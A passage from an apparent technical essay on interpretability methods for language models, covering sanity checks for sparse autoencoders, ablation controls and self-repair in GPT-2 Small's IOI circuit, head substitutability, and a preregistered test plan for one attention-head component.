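Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized the dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In some SAEs, they froze the decoder directions or the encoder weights at random values. In others, they let each decoder direction train but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 on detecting a concept with a single feature, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72.

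The closest results came from directions that could move during training, which were only partly random. The limit on their movement, a cosine similarity of 0.8, let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length. With completely frozen directions, one type of SAE had an editing score of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with its normal 0.72 to 0.74, so training the dictionary does help. But even the frozen version edits facts fairly well, because a dictionary of 73,728 directions offers many ways to produce a desired change. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence for a component unless random directions do clearly worse.

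A good null control removes only the property that the researcher claims to have found. The random-weight control for the head communities in GPT-2 Small did not meet this standard, because it also removed most of the grouping by layer.

### Known answers

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of them. These three still explained 71% of the variance because the directions they recovered were the most common. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all directions were equally common.

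Real models have no such list, but a researcher can construct a partial one for a single task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. They labeled each prompt with the correct name, the repeated name and the order in which the two first appear. From these labels they computed a supervised dictionary, in which each direction stands for one value of one label. They then compared it with SAEs in three ways:

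- **Reconstruction.** They replaced activations in the circuit with the dictionary's version of them and measured how much of the model's margin between the names survived. They also removed the dictionary's version and kept only its error.
- **Control.** They took two prompts that differed in one label and exchanged a few features between them. They compared the result with transplanting the whole activation. A search selected the features for each prompt, so features without a readable meaning could do well too.
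- **Interpretation.** They checked how well the prompts that activated a feature matched the labels.

SAEs trained on IOI prompts and on general text both contained interpretable features for the task. Those trained on IOI prompts needed fewer changes to edit the model, but both kinds controlled it less well than the supervised dictionary. The supervised dictionary worked well, which shows that a sparse dictionary can represent the information, so the SAEs' weaker results are a failure of the training method.

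Makelov and colleagues found two reasons an SAE can lack a component for a concept. When two concepts were present in the same activations and one was even slightly larger, the SAE tended to learn only the larger one. SAEs also split concepts with just two values, such as which of two names comes first, into many features without a clear meaning. A missing component is therefore weak evidence that the heads don't compute the concept.

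This test depends on labels people chose. A dictionary could describe the model's computation correctly in other terms and still score poorly on interpretation, as with the small IOI model whose heads wrote sums and differences of names. The control test only reduces this problem, because the researcher still decides which changes to aim for.

### Removing a component and removing whole heads

Suppose a component has activity $s(t)$ at token $t$, and head $h$ writes it to the residual stream along the vector $w_h$. To ablate the component, the researcher changes the output $o_h(t)$ of every head that takes part in it:

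$$o_h'(t) = o_h(t) - \big(s(t) - \bar s\big)\, w_h$$

Here $\bar s$ is the component's average activity. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that using averages instead of zeros makes the model less likely to receive activations that don't occur in normal use. The subtraction also leaves the rest of each head's output unchanged, including whatever the decomposition failed to reconstruct.

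A researcher can compare the effects of ablating a component and of completely ablating the heads it spans. If the component carries the behavior, removing it should cause most of the damage to that behavior that removing the heads causes, and far less damage to everything else. If removing the heads damages the behavior much more, the component is missing part of the mechanism. If removing the component harms predictions on unrelated text as much as removing the heads does, the component's description is too narrow.

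Random vectors show how much damage any change of that kind would do, if the researcher scales them until their sum is as long as the component's. Matching the vectors head by head would bias the comparison in favor of the real component. For example, if four heads each write a vector of length 1 in the same direction, their sum has length 4. Four random vectors of length 1 are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their sum has a length of only about 2.

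Uniformly random directions are too weak a control, because heads write mostly in certain directions and later layers may hardly react to the others. Random vectors with the same covariance as each head's real outputs are better controls, as are other components of the same size from the same decomposition.

### Compensation by later heads

Even with good controls, an ablation can underestimate a component's importance because later parts of the model can compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that this happens between attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could teach it to compensate.

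Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads. A head's *direct effect* is what its output itself adds to the logit of the right token. *Self-repair* is the part of the loss that the rest of the model makes up for:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many late heads in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

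Possibly 30% of it came from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$. For a head with no later layers to react to it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

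Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. This is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head's output has changed. Replacing a head's output with zeros can make this distortion especially large.

Other heads in the IOI circuit compensate when the name movers are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers from GPT-2 Small, and the margin between the names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Ablation without freezing had therefore shown only about a third of the name movers' effect.

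To find backup heads without knowing them in advance, they ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads instead, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, and the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers specifically, not to damage in general.

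### When one head can replace another

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't react to each other's removal. But a researcher can still ask whether one could do the other's job. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, remove head $i$, multiply the output of head $j$ by a factor $\alpha$, and measure how much of the damage this repairs on input $x$:

$$S_{i\to j}(x) = 1 - \frac{\min_\alpha D_{i\to j}(x;\alpha)}{D_i^{\text{drop}}(x)}$$

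The denominator is the change in the model's output when head $i$ is missing. The numerator is the change that remains after choosing the best $\alpha$. A score of 1 means full replacement and 0 means no help.

In a vision transformer, the best substitute repaired 37% of the damage on average. This figure needs a baseline because the score can't be negative when leaving head $j$ unchanged is an option. Substitutes chosen at random or by other rules repaired 20 to 26% when the researchers tuned $\alpha$ for each image.

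The best substitute also depended on the image. Out of five candidates, the most frequent winner was best for only 31% of 32 images, close to the roughly 29% expected if the winner were random each time. But the choice wasn't just noise, since the winner stayed the same in 83% of cases when the researchers slightly changed an image's colors. Similarity between heads barely predicted the substitution score, with rank correlations of 0.02 for attention patterns, 0.01 for output directions and about zero for weights. Heads that look alike therefore don't necessarily do the same job, so a method that groups them by weights or attention patterns may group heads that do different jobs.

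In the Qwen2.5 language models, the score of the best substitute rose from 0.27 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.44 at 14 billion. Larger models have more candidate heads, but the score also rose when each head had only two candidates. Ablating one head at a time may therefore become less informative as models grow. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if two components perform the same function, removing either one alone has little effect, but removing both can have a large one.

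### Why several decompositions can be valid

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. A defender of shared components can accept both points and still hold that the components are real.

Suppose one run finds the components $a$ and $b$, and another finds $a+b$ and $a-b$. The runs share no component, yet both pairs span the same plane and correctly predict the effect of removing it. Dictionaries can also differ in their level of detail. Separate features for "blue" and "square" are convenient for changing an object's color, while a single feature for "blue square" gives a shorter description of the object. In both cases, two dictionaries can divide the same structure differently and still be right about the model.

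Gerasimov and colleagues provide evidence for this view. They trained a classifier to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs. This suggests that unstable features lie in similar regions of the space across SAEs, although their individual directions change. In artificial data, SAEs also recovered the subspace of some known features without recovering the features themselves. But the subspaces in GPT-2 are large, with an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, so two of them would overlap considerably by chance. The artificial result can also be read as evidence against this view, since the true features existed and the SAEs missed them.

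This reply is convincing for components that have passed an intervention test. The existence of other decompositions isn't enough to refute such a component, though reproducibility alone doesn't make a component a unit either. But anyone who relies on this argument has to give up claims that require one correct list of a layer's behaviors, including the claim of attention superposition.

### A test plan for one component

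Suppose a researcher trains a dictionary on the combined outputs of all heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small. One component has large loadings on the four S-inhibition heads. At the end of IOI prompts, it is active if the repeated name came first in the opening pair and inactive if it came second. The researcher proposes that the four heads jointly send one signal that steers the name movers' attention away from the repeated name's position. Merullo and colleagues have shown that directions in two of these heads can have this effect, but not that all four heads form a unit.

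The researcher should choose the prompts, measurements and thresholds before running the tests. The prompts should use new names, several sentence structures and words other than "and" between the names, because Kissane and colleagues found that an earlier signal in this circuit partly depends on "and". The thresholds in this table are arbitrary, but setting them in advance prevents the researcher from adjusting them to fit the results.

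| Test | Result that counts for the component | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train with ten seeds, two dictionary sizes and two samples of text | The direction and the four loadings recur in at least nine of ten runs in each setting | The component moves to other heads, or splits into parts that involve different heads |
| Repeat the analysis with random weights | No component separates the two name orders as well | Some component separates them about as well |
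| Compare with labeled prompts | In each head, the component points along the difference between the average outputs for the two orders | It follows particular names or sentence structures |
| Remove it from all four heads | It has at least 80% of the effect of removing the heads, does under 20% of their damage on ordinary text, and has more effect than 99 of 100 matched random directions | Random directions have a similar effect, or the damage to ordinary text is just as broad |
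| Give it the value from the opposite order | The name movers avoid the other position, whatever the names are | The margin shrinks, but attention doesn't shift to the other name |
| Move the signal into one head | The name movers respond as before | Some name movers respond and others don't |

Later heads may compensate for the removed signal, which complicates the removal test. Freezing all of them would prevent this but would also block the effect being tested, since the signal is supposed to work by changing what the name movers attend to. The researcher should therefore measure the name movers' attention directly, then freeze the other later heads and measure the margin.

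The last test checks whether the four heads' contributions form one signal. The researcher removes the component from three of the heads and amplifies it in the fourth until the name movers' attention is as close as possible to the original. As a baseline, the researcher amplifies a random direction by the same procedure. The researcher makes all the edits in the residual stream after layer 8 so that the layer 8 heads don't react to changes in layer 7. If the four heads write in exactly the same direction, the test is uninformative, because later layers receive only the sum, which doesn't depend on how much each head contributed. If they write in different directions, success means that the name movers respond to those directions in the same way.

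Mixed results can also be useful. If removal and reversal work but the component changes from seed to seed, the researcher should test the subspace that the versions share and not claim to have found a single direction. If the component passes every test except the last, the four heads are probably several units that respond to the same cue but send separate signals.
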